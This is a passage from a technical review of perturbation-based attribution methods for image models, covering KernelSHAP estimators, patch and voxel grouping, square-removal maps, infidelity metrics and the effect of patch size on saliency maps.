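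Musco and Witter needed far fewer runs than the worst-case bound in tests on eight tabular datasets with tree-based models. They used ten runs per feature, which would be 1,960 runs for 196 patches. On Communities, the hardest dataset, the mean squared error was 11.8% of the squared length of the true scores for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the optimised version in a widely used software library, and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Averaged over the datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised version.

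Much of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing each mask with its complement, which keeps what the first mask removes. In Musco and Witter's tests, this reduced the error by a factor of about four or more. Pairing helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs, so anything the outputs have in common cancels.

More flexible approximations can do better still. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) approximates the model's response to masks with decision trees, then corrects the remaining error by sampling. With budgets of up to 640 runs per unit, its error was sometimes several orders of magnitude lower than Leverage SHAP's, depending on how well the trees fitted.

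*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new pair of masks based on the results of previous runs. A statistical model predicts the unobserved outputs and their uncertainty, and the program runs the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error of the methods compared at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it sometimes needed only about half as many runs as its closest competitor. However, choosing the masks takes time. ShapleyOG had the advantage when a run took a tenth of a second or more, but when a run took a hundredth of a second, a simpler method reached the same accuracy sooner. Many image classifiers take less than a hundredth of a second per image when they process images in batches.

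These results don't show that anyone can estimate pixel-level values accurately. The image tests in *ShapleyOG* used 14 superpixels or 16 patches, few enough to compute exact values with at most 65,536 runs. The largest problem had 1,024 units, about a fiftieth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Rundel and colleagues leave open whether their method stays more accurate than the alternatives on very large problems.

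### Grouping voxels in medical scans

Three-dimensional scans make the need for grouping much clearer. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that marks the lymph nodes and spleen in whole-body CT scans. An average scan has about 62 million voxels (237 by 512 by 512), the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Running the network once on a masked input took around 3.6 seconds, even for a cropped part of the scan. At that speed, removing each voxel of a full scan once would take about seven years.

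To make KernelSHAP affordable, they first limited each explanation to a region selected by an expert and the surrounding voxels that could affect the network's output there. They then divided this volume in three ways:

- whole organs, giving about nine units;
- regular blocks of voxels, or supervoxels, typically giving several hundred units;
- the same supervoxels split wherever they crossed an organ boundary, which again gave several hundred.

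Removed voxels took the value of air. The network processes a scan in overlapping windows, so the program stored the original output for each window and reused it whenever a mask left that window unchanged. This avoided recomputing 32% of windows with whole organs, 15% with regular supervoxels and 30% with the split ones.

Brioso and colleagues chose the number of masks by checking when the scores stopped changing and how well the regression predicted outputs on masks it had not used. They used 1,000 masks for organs and 2,000 for supervoxels. An explanation took about one hour with organs, two and a half hours with regular supervoxels and two hours with the split ones. Because explanations took so long, they tested only eight scans.

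Nine organs have only 512 subsets, so trying them all would take about half as many runs as the sample and give exact Shapley values. With 300 supervoxels there would be about $10^{90}$ subsets, so only sampling is possible.

The choice of units also affected how good the explanations appeared. Brioso and colleagues removed units from most to least important, then in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two output curves. When the output was the overlap with the original segmentation, the normalised gap was 0.84 for regular supervoxels, 0.70 for split supervoxels and 0.59 for organs. However, some regular supervoxels contained the tissue that the network was supposed to mark, so removing them directly lowered the score. Brioso and colleagues therefore warn that this comparison partly measures the choice of units. When they measured false positives instead, the split supervoxels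 did best, with a gap of 0.67 against 0.48 for the regular ones.

### What the argument for patches needs

Nobody can try every combination of 196 patches either, so being unable to try every mask is no reason to prefer patches to pixels. It also doesn't rule out using KernelSHAP on pixels, since KernelSHAP needs only a sample of the masks. Yeh and colleagues report KernelSHAP results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose 784 pixels per image allow about $10^{236}$ subsets, but they report none for ImageNet.

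The argument must instead be that a useful estimate takes too many runs to be practical for pixels, but not for patches. The minimum of 50,175 masks and the quadratic growth in the example both support this for general-purpose estimators. This is still a weaker claim than impossibility. The error depends on how well the approximation fits, so a method that assumed neighbouring pixels had similar scores could need far fewer runs, though that assumption is itself a loose form of grouping.

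Superpixels or organs reduce computation as much as square patches do if there are equally few of them, and hierarchical methods can divide only the regions that matter. Any grouping also changes the Shapley values themselves, so a patch-level map is not simply a faster estimate of the pixel-level map.

Square removal groups pixels and also removes only one square at a time, so it needs much less computation than estimating Shapley values over patches. But it doesn't solve the problem of distant, redundant patches, because it never removes separate squares together.

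## Square removal step by step

Yeh and colleagues treat an attribution map as a set of predictions. If the scores in a region add up to 0.3, removing that region should lower the model's output by 0.3. Infidelity measures how far these predictions are from the actual drops in output. The square-removal map has the lowest infidelity when every removed region is a square.

### Infidelity

Let $x$ be the image as a list of pixel values, $f$ the model's output for one class, and $I$ a random change to subtract from the image. An explanation $\Phi$ gives one number per pixel, and its infidelity is

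$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the predicted drop and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the observed one.

In this form, $\Phi_i$ is an effect per unit of pixel value, much like a gradient. Multiplying it by the difference between the pixel and the baseline gives a score $\phi_i$ for the pixel as a whole. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a removal covers pixel $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\Delta(z)$ be the score drop. Infidelity then becomes

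$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i z_i\phi_i - \Delta(z)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Yeh and colleagues use this second form for squares. It works for any unit, including patches and superpixels.

Infidelity grew out of Sensitivity-n, with which Ancona and colleagues tested maps by removing random sets of $n$ pixels and recording the correlation between the removed pixels' summed attribution scores and the drop in the classifier's score. Yeh and colleagues allow any kind of random removal and replace the correlation with a mean squared error, which is easier to minimise. *Captum* (2020), the paper on a software library of the same name, therefore describes infidelity as a generalisation of Sensitivity-n.

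In the earlier photograph of a dog, removing the head lowers the probability by 0.2, removing the body lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The Shapley values predict drops of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.8. If every removal takes out only the head or only the body, each prediction is wrong by 0.25 and the infidelity is 0.0625. If every removal takes out the whole dog, the infidelity of the same map is zero.

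### The map with the lowest infidelity

Setting the derivative of the infidelity with respect to every score to zero gives a system of linear equations:

$$A\phi = b, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[z\,\Delta(z)].$$

The solution is $\phi^* = A^{-1}b$ when $A$ has an inverse. Whether it has one depends on the removals. $A_{ij}$ is the probability that a removal covers both pixel $i$ and pixel $j$, and $b_i$ is the average score drop over all removals, with the drop counted as zero for removals that miss pixel $i$.

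This is ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept. The masks are the inputs, the score drops are the values to predict, and the fitted coefficients are the map.

Yeh and colleagues write the solution differently, using integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path between two images. They present the result as a combination of that method and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image. But the integrated gradient appears in the formula only as a product with $I$, and that product always equals the score drop. The calculation therefore needs no gradients and works for any model that returns an output.

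For the dog, suppose the removals are the head, the body and both together, each a third of the time. The equations $2\phi_h + \phi_b = 1.0$ and $\phi_h + 2\phi_b = 0.9$ give scores of 0.37 for the head and 0.27 for the body. Each of the three predictions is wrong by about 0.17, so the infidelity is 0.028. No map can bring it to zero, because the scores would have to be 0.2 for the head and 0.1 for the body, which do not add up to the 0.8 for removing both.

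### Known methods as special cases

Changing how pixels are randomly removed changes $A$ and $b$, and some choices give familiar methods as solutions. The simplest case removes one pixel at a time, with all $d$ pixels equally likely. No removal covers two pixels, so $A$ has $1/d$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since $b_i$ is the score drop from removing pixel $i$, divided by $d$, the solution gives each pixel its own score drop, which is the same result as single-pixel occlusion.

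With KernelSHAP's subset distribution, minimising infidelity becomes KernelSHAP's own regression, so the solution is the Shapley values.

| Random removal | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Change one pixel by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| Replace one pixel with the baseline | Single-pixel occlusion |
| Replace the whole image with the baseline | Any map whose scores add up to the total drop |
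| Replace subsets drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution | Shapley values |
| Replace one square patch | The square-removal map |

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended this view to eight methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They showed that occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME all use least squares to fit a linear model to a classifier's outputs on masked inputs, and differ only in how they draw or weight the masks. The scheme does not cover some methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass.

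### The procedure with squares

To compute a square-removal map:

1. Choose a baseline and a range of side lengths, and run the model on the original image.
2. Draw a square of random size and position.
3. Fill the square with the baseline, run the model, and record the mask $z$ and the score drop $\Delta(z)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average $zz^{\top}$ over all the draws to estimate $A$, and average $z\,\Delta(z)$ to estimate $b$.
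6. Solve $(A + \lambda \,\text{Id})\,\phi = b$, where $\text{Id}$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number.
7. Arrange the scores $\phi$ as an image.

The regression in step 6 separates the effects of pixels that share squares. Suppose only the middle pixel in a row of three affects the output, and removing it lowers the output by 0.6. The possible removals are the three single pixels and the two adjacent pairs. If each pixel's score were the average drop over the removals that cover it, the outer pixels would get 0.3 each, because half of their removals also cover the middle. The regression gives scores of 0, 0.6 and 0, which predict all five drops exactly.

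On a real image, the scores of neighbouring pixels are hard to separate. Away from the edges, 95% of the squares of side 20 that cover a given pixel also cover its right-hand neighbour. The difference between the two scores therefore depends on the few squares that cover only one of the pixels, and small irregularities in their score drops can produce large swings in the solution. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $A$ limits these swings. This is equivalent to minimising the infidelity plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared scores, so a pixel gets a large score only if the data strongly support it. Yeh and colleagues report that this made their maps much more stable.

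### The 2019 settings

Yeh and colleagues drew 20,000 random squares per image and used a baseline of 0. They chose different sizes for the three datasets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 by 28 | 32 by 32 | 224 by 224 |
| Side of the squares, in pixels | 1 to 10 | 1 to 15 | 10 to 30 |
| Possible squares | 5,605 | 9,655 | 883,295 |

The last row gives the number of positions where a square fits inside the image. For the two small datasets, this number is smaller than the 20,000 draws, so removing each square once and weighting the results would give the exact answer with less computation.

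On ImageNet, memory was the obstacle because the matrix $A$ has one row and one column per unit. With 50,176 pixels, it has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up about 10 GB at 4 bytes an entry. Yeh and colleagues therefore gave each 2 by 2 block of pixels a single score. This leaves 12,544 units and shrinks the matrix to a sixteenth of its size, 0.63 GB. The work of solving the equations grows with the cube of the number of units, so it falls by a factor of about 64. Grouping also helps the regression, because 20,000 score drops cannot determine 50,176 separate scores.

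At 1,000 model runs per second, 20,000 squares take 20 seconds. This is far less compute than a usable estimate of Shapley values over pixels needs, which is the comparison Yeh and colleagues had in mind, but more than other patch methods need. Removing each patch of a 14 by 14 grid once takes 197 runs, and estimating Shapley values over those patches would take 1,960 runs at Musco and Witter's rate of ten per unit. The extra runs allow the squares to overlap and produce scores on a much finer grid.

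### Results on the three datasets

For each dataset, Yeh and colleagues averaged the infidelity of each method over 50 images, using 1,000 random squares per image. The gradient-based methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each with and without SmoothGrad.

| Infidelity (lower is better) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
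| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not scored |
| Best gradient-based map | 1.72 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| Worst gradient-based map | 2.38 | 16.03 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP has no ImageNet score because it produced only noise there, even with pixels grouped 2 by 2. Noise is expected with 12,544 units and any practical number of masks. Yeh and colleagues do not report how many masks they used, so the failure shows that KernelSHAP struggles with very small units, but not that it would fail with patches.

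Before scoring a map, they multiplied it by the constant $\beta$ that makes its predictions fit best. Otherwise a map could lose merely because its scores are in different units. Writing $p(z)$ for the predicted drop, the best constant and the resulting infidelity are

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}, \qquad \text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,\Delta]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}.$$

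After rescaling, the infidelity can be no larger than the mean squared score drop $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$, which is the infidelity of a map of zeros. Probabilities can't drop by more than 1, so infidelities near 16 on CIFAR-10 mean that the outputs there were raw scores. Dividing each infidelity by its dataset's $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$ would show how much of the model's response each map predicts. Without these values, infidelities can be compared within a column but not between columns, so 0.04 on ImageNet is not necessarily a better fit than 2.27 on CIFAR-10.

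Guided backpropagation had the second-lowest square infidelity on ImageNet, at 0.15, compared with 0.23 or more for the other gradient-based maps. But Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation gives visually similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights. A map can evidently do fairly well on square infidelity while depending little on what the model has learned.

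Most of an MNIST image is black, and so is the baseline, so covering a background pixel changes nothing. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and gradients multiplied by the pixel value all give such a pixel a score of zero. The regression on masks that produces the square map can give it a non-zero score whenever this improves the predictions for larger squares. This lowers the infidelity but assigns importance to pixels that have no effect, and it may explain part of the gap between 0.46 and 1.20.

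Yeh and colleagues repeated the MNIST test on a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. Infidelity fell for every map, to 0.06 for square removal, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and between 0.20 and 0.36 for the gradient-based maps. They had predicted the drop for gradients, because gradients describe a model better when its response is closer to a straight line.

The square map also highlighted dark objects in ImageNet photographs more consistently than the gradient-based maps did, probably because the gradient-based maps were multiplied by the difference between the image and the baseline. This multiplication gives a pixel close to the baseline a score near zero, however much the model relies on it.

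### Scoring a map on its own removals

The table above ranks maps by their average squared error over random squares, which is the quantity the square-removal map minimises. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that its win is therefore expected. They also ran the test with removals drawn from KernelSHAP's distribution, and there KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity.

The dog example reproduces the problem with just two units. The table gives the infidelity of three maps, each the best possible for one kind of removal.

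| Map (head, body) | Head or body alone | Head, body or both | Always both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (0.20, 0.10) | **0** | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Fit to all three removals (0.37, 0.27) | 0.028 | **0.028** | 0.028 |
| Shapley values (0.45, 0.35) | 0.063 | 0.042 | **0** |

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation fits a model well over one set of changes to the input, there is always another set on which its largest error is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best linear explanation over all inputs. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until one specifies which changes matter. The exception is a linear model, for which a single explanation can be exact everywhere.

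The test is still circular when it uses newly drawn squares, because they have the same shapes, sizes and fill as the squares used to make the map. New squares do guard against a map that merely fits the noise in its own sample, but they hardly do so on MNIST, where 20,000 draws cover more than 90% of the 5,605 possible squares.

The results therefore can't show that squares are a better choice of removal than random subsets. Support for that has to come from the arguments about neighbouring pixels and computation. The table can show how well maps that weren't fitted to squares predict the effect of covering one. KernelSHAP fairly beats the gradient-based maps at this on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

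A fairer test of the square map would use removals it was not fitted to, such as superpixels, squares with a different fill, or two distant squares at once. Removing two squares would be the hardest case, because the map badly underestimates the effect of covering two distant regions that duplicate each other.

### Evidence from other tests

Yeh and colleagues report three other tests. One checks whether a map changes when the model does. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with random weights and computed the rank correlation between the maps for the original and altered networks. A high correlation means the map depends little on that layer. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlation was 0.28 for square removal and 0.57 to 0.62 for plain and integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad. When they kept the signs, every method did well, though square removal (0.13)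 did slightly worse than smoothed gradients (0.10).

This result is better evidence for the square map than the map's infidelity, because nobody fitted the map to this test. But random noise would also pass, with a correlation near zero, so a good result is stronger evidence for a map that is also stable.

The square map was unstable on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues scaled each map to length 1, changed the image's pixels by at most 0.1, and recorded the largest distance between the old and new maps over 50 such changes. Square removal averaged 1.33, the worst of all the methods on ImageNet, and smoothed guided backpropagation had the best result, 0.41. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.41 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92, while a distance of 1.33 corresponds to only 0.12, which means the old and new maps have little in common.

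This instability has two possible causes. The model's response to covering a square may itself change when the image changes slightly. Alternatively, 20,000 squares may be too few to estimate 12,544 scores reliably, in which case two runs on the same image would also disagree. Repeating the procedure on an unchanged image would distinguish the two, but Yeh and colleagues do not report doing this. On MNIST, which has far fewer scores to estimate, the square map was the most stable in the same comparison, at 0.24. This is consistent with too few squares being the cause, although the models and images also differ.

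For the remaining test, Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen participants saw a picture, the prediction and a map, and had to say which half the network was using. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, compared with 53% for integrated gradients, 50% for smoothed gradients and 47% for plain gradients. Guessing would give 50%. Each method had 32 trials, so these figures correspond to 28, 17, 16 and 15 correct answers.

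The difference is large, but the winning map came from removing the left and right halves of the picture, not from square removal. Those halves were also the two options participants had to choose between. The study supports matching the removal to the question, but it provides no evidence about small random squares, which would have produced a much more detailed and possibly noisier map.

### Infidelity as a test for other methods

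Since 2019, researchers seem to have used square removal more to score other methods than to make maps. This avoids the circularity as long as none of the methods being tested was fitted to squares. However, infidelity scores from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers use the term "infidelity" for very different procedures.

Part of the variety comes from differences in software. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, removes square patches by default. Captum requires users to supply their own way of changing the image, according to its *Metrics* documentation.

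| | What changes in the image | Changes per image | Map rescaled by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, ImageNet | One square, side 10 to 30 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Quantus, default | Square patches, side 4, filled with black | 10 | No |
| Captum, default | Whatever the user supplies | 10 | No |

The default 4 by 4 patch covers 0.03% of a 224 by 224 photograph, while the squares in the 2019 paper covered between 0.2% and 1.8%. Using the default 10 random changes instead of 1,000 makes the sampling error about ten times as large. The example in Captum's documentation adds faint random noise to every pixel instead of removing any, and on that test the plain gradient is close to the best possible map. A third library, attribench, rescales each map by $\beta$ and lets users choose among ways of changing the image.

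Published formulas for infidelity also vary. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) defines it by multiplying each feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. Doing this to an image's pixels would leave a fainter, noisy copy of the whole picture, much like the random pixel removal that squares were meant to replace.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue that removing square patches suits images better than removing random single pixels, because neighbouring pixels form edges, textures and parts of objects. They changed another test from random pixels to patches for the same reason. They set up Quantus to fill the square patches with random values and to rescale each map. They accept that any choice of removal biases the evaluation, and present their scores as valid only for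 this protocol.

Infidelity varied widely between images. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a VGG network, plain gradients had a mean infidelity of 100 with a standard deviation of 108, while the best of the paper's own methods had a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 13. The two patch-based tests also separated the methods to different degrees. On a vision transformer, infidelity was 12.6 for integrated gradients and 1.6 for the paper's best method, an eightfold difference. The other test correlates the attribution scores in grey-filled patches with the resulting drops in the classifier's score. The same two methods had correlations of 0.07 and 0.12, with standard deviations above 0.3.

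Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) made the broadest independent comparison in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They scored 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Square infidelity was one of more than a dozen measures, and they computed it with the 1,000 samples and rescaling used in the 2019 paper. Most measures correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests they capture different properties of a map. Most also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, and results on one dataset often did not carry over to another.

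On larger images, Gevaert and colleagues found that the methods fell into two groups that did well on different measures. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which here used superpixels, produce coarse maps, while several gradient-based methods produce fine-grained ones. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the split. If so, a good score partly reflects how well the map's level of detail matches the size of the pieces that the test removes.

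Low infidelity also does not show how a method divides credit between pixels that act together. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) sets out three principles for dividing such joint effects fairly and compares them with square infidelity on small networks. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity, but some methods with low infidelity did not satisfy them. This can happen because infidelity depends only on the total score inside each square, and many ways of dividing the credit can give similar totals.

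The harshest criticism comes from Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They tested infidelity and three other measures on decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly. The trees predicted a number from 128 by 128 pictures of circles, squares and crosses. For each picture, the supposedly perfect explanation marked the pixels that the tree had checked, weighted by how much each check helped to sort the training data. They expected these explanations to have an infidelity of zero. Using Quantus, they got an average of 5.99 on plain black backgrounds, with values up to 481, and an average of 86 million on textured ones. They concluded that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use.

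It was wrong to expect an infidelity of zero. A list of the pixels that a tree checks accurately describes its reasoning, but the weights in the list are not predictions of how much the score drops when pixels are removed. Also, no set of additive scores can match the drop for every removal when the effect of one pixel depends on another, as it does in a tree.

The size of the infidelity scores suggests a problem with the scale of the maps. The label formula only gives values between −0.92 and 0.92, and a regression tree predicts averages of its training labels, so no removal could change the output by more than 1.83. A map of zeros would therefore have had an infidelity of at most 3.4, better than the average for the "perfect" explanation. Rescaling each map by $\beta$, as in the 2019 paper, would have kept every score within the same limit.

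## How patch size shapes the map

Covering a square gives one number for all the pixels inside it. The detail in the map depends on the size of the squares and on how the method turns those numbers into pixel scores. Squares blur the map even in the simplest case, an additive model, where removing pixels lowers the output by the sum of their contributions, though real classifiers are not additive.

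### Two blurs

Let $c_{x,y}$ be the contribution of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$. Removing a square of side $k$ whose top-left corner is at $(a,b)$ lowers the output by

$$\Delta(a,b) = \sum_{x=a}^{a+k-1}\;\sum_{y=b}^{b+k-1} c_{x,y}.$$

Sliding the square across the image therefore applies a *box filter* to the contributions, a blur that replaces each pixel's value with the sum or average of the values in a square around it.

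Suppose only one pixel matters and the squares are 16 pixels wide. Every square that covers the pixel produces the same drop. A program that plots each drop at the centre of its square will draw a flat block, 16 pixels wide, around the important pixel. Other programs give each pixel the average drop of all the squares that cover it, which applies the box filter a second time. A pixel $x$ columns and $y$ rows away from the important one then gets

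$$\left(1-\frac{|x|}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{|y|}{k}\right)$$

of the full score. The single pixel becomes a pyramid 31 pixels wide.

*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this averaging in a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, which used patches 10 pixels wide. Seo, Oh and Oh observed that the method's scores spread inside objects and leaked into the background.

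Least squares is meant to undo the blur by finding pixel scores whose sums match the drops. A row of four pixels with true contributions (0, 1, 0, 0) shows how well this can work. If each removal covers two adjacent pixels, the three possible removals give drops of 1, 1 and 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average drop of the windows covering the pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
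| Least squares, smallest scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Averaging gives pixel 1 the same score as pixel 2, even though pixel 1 contributes nothing. Least squares ranks pixel 2 first, but it also gives pixel 4 a negative score, as though that pixel were evidence against the label.

The negative score appears because three drops cannot determine four contributions. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1, −1) to the map leaves every drop unchanged, since each window of two contains one +1 and one −1, so infinitely many maps fit the drops exactly. The usual choice is the *minimum-norm* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared scores. Here that sum is 0.75, compared with 1 for the true contributions, so this choice gives the wrong map.

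The same shortage occurs in two dimensions. An image of $n$ by $n$ pixels has $(n-k+1)^2$ positions for a square of side $k$, which leaves

$$n^2-(n-k+1)^2$$

independent patterns that no drop can detect. For a 224 by 224 image and squares of side 16, there are 43,681 positions for 50,176 pixels, and 6,495 undetectable patterns. They include any vertical stripes that repeat every 16 pixels and sum to zero over each repeat.

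### Mixing sizes

Yeh and colleagues define square removal with patches of a "predefined length", which would leave these patterns undetermined. In their experiments, however, they drew the side length from a range, which largely solves the problem.

In the four-pixel row, once windows of three are added, only the true map, (0, 1, 0, 0), fits all five drops. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) sums to 1 in one of these windows and −1 in the other, so adding it to the map would change the predicted drops.

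In two dimensions, two patch sizes can still miss some patterns. For example, squares with sides of 16 and 17 pixels both miss patterns that repeat every 16 pixels in one direction and every 17 in the other, and whose positive and negative values cancel. In general, two sides $k$ and $m$ with no common factor leave $2(k-1)(m-1)$ such patterns, or 480 for 16 and 17. Adding a third side that shares no factor with either eliminates them all if the image is large enough, and removing single pixels also eliminates them.

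Three square sizes can also be enough for continuous images. *Nonperiodic sampling and the local three squares theorem* (Gröchenig, Heil and Walnut, 2000) gives an elementary proof that averages over squares of three sizes determine a function on a large enough square region exactly when no two of the side lengths have a rational ratio. The 2019 range for ImageNet, 10 to 30 pixels, includes 11, 13 and 17, so removing every square with a side length in that range would determine every pixel's contribution to an additive model.

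A unique answer can still be an unreliable one. With a single size, the drops from four neighbouring positions combine to give

$$\Delta(a,b)-\Delta(a+1,b)-\Delta(a,b+1)+\Delta(a+1,b+1) = c_{a,b}-c_{a+k,b}-c_{a,b+k}+c_{a+k,b+k}.$$

Pixel-level detail thus comes from small differences between large sums. In the earlier example of an output that rises by 0.8, the average pixel contributes 0.000016 and the average square 16 pixels wide contributes 0.0041. If the model departs from additivity by 1% of the average drop, independently at each position, the combined error is about 0.00008, five times the average pixel's contribution.

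The $\lambda$ in Yeh and colleagues' regression controls such errors by suppressing fine detail. With squares of side 15, a uniform pattern of +1 contributions sums to 225 in every square, while a checkerboard of +1 and −1 sums to 1 or −1. Least squares uses the squared sums, so the evidence for the uniform pattern is about 50,000 times as strong. A $\lambda$ large enough to shrink the checkerboard to a tenth of its true size reduces the uniform pattern by only 0.02%. The resulting map is therefore smooth even when the true contributions are not.

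### What happens when the patch size changes

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how the sliding-square map depends on patch size. They placed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, making the ball 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in another. They then covered each image with square patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

The marked region around the small ball grew with the patch. Blurring alone would produce this, since any patch that touches the ball can lower the score. If every such patch did lower it, the region would be 23 pixels wide with the smallest patch and 71 with the largest. Bansal and colleagues then enlarged the grid of recorded drops to the full size of the image. The centres of the largest patches, which are 53 pixels wide, span only 172 pixels, so enlarging the grid stretches the map by about 30% and would widen the 71-pixel region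 to roughly 92.

The large ball had the opposite problem, with a map that was blank for patches of side 5, 17 and 29. An additive model would show small drops here, but a probability close to 1 barely changes when only part of the evidence is removed. The table illustrates this with a simple model in which the probability of "tennis ball" is 0.998 with the ball in view and 0.001 without it. In this model, the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, fall in proportion to the area covered.

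| Side of the patch | Share of the 84-pixel ball covered | Drop in probability in the simple model | Map that Bansal and colleagues obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.0001 | Blank |
| 17 | 5% | 0.002 | Blank |
| 29 | 15% | 0.01 | Blank |
| 41 | 30% | 0.09 | Not blank |
| 53 | 51% | 0.61 | Not blank |

In this model, recording the change in log-odds would show the effect of small patches, but it would not help with a classifier that needs only part of the ball.

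Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure the effect of patch size, moving the patch three pixels at a time. They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They also measured each map's error in locating the main object, and how much that error varied when only the patch size changed.

| | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of side 29 to sides 5, 17, 41 and 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
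| Similarity of side 53 to sides 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Localisation error, sides 5 to 53 (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| Localisation error, sides 52 to 54 (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.35 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |

Changing the patch's side by one pixel barely changed how the map looked, yet the localisation error varied by about a quarter of its mean. This variation doesn't show in dataset averages because the error rises for some photographs and falls for others. Training the networks to resist adversarial noise did not clearly make the maps less sensitive to patch size. Across the wide range of sizes, the similarity between maps was 0.65 for the robust GoogLeNet and 0.69 for the robust ResNet-50.

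The same results do not show one size to be consistently best. On the insertion test, where higher is better, patches of about 53 pixels averaged 0.51 for GoogLeNet and 0.60 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.41 and 0.48 across all five sizes. On the deletion test, where lower is better, these large patches did slightly worse than the five-size average, scoring 0.16 against 0.15 for GoogLeNet and 0.26 against 0.23 for ResNet-50.

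These numbers may not carry over to vision transformers. A 16-pixel square that lines up with a typical transformer's patch grid covers one patch completely, but if it is moved 8 pixels diagonally, it partly covers four. So the square's position relative to the grid could matter as well as its size.

Removing single pixels works better than removing patches when the evidence is smaller than any practical patch. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, explained networks that play video games, whose input is mostly small figures on a plain background. They tested square patches 1 to 10 pixels wide on ten Pac-Man frames, with black and grey fills and two ways of reading the output. All four single-pixel versions scored higher than any version with larger patches. The best single-pixel version had a combined insertion score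 of 6.76, compared with 2.33 for the best version with 2 by 2 patches.

The single-pixel map took about 11 seconds, compared with 2.8 for 2 by 2 patches, so Huber and colleagues used the larger patches in their main experiments. Their test also favors sharp maps, because it restores individual pixels in order of score. When the patches were blurred circles instead of solid squares, a radius of 2 did better than the smallest radius, 1, in one method and worse in another.

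More recent work on other kinds of data describes the same trade-off. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) estimates patch-level Shapley values for networks that diagnose machine faults from signals. On a simulated signal, small and medium patches produced maps that distinguished a component that indicated the fault from one that did not, but a larger patch did not. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used windows of 50 time steps on brain recordings, moving them 25 steps at a time, as a compromise between larger windows, which can hide local patterns, and smaller ones, which can fail to disturb patterns spread over time.

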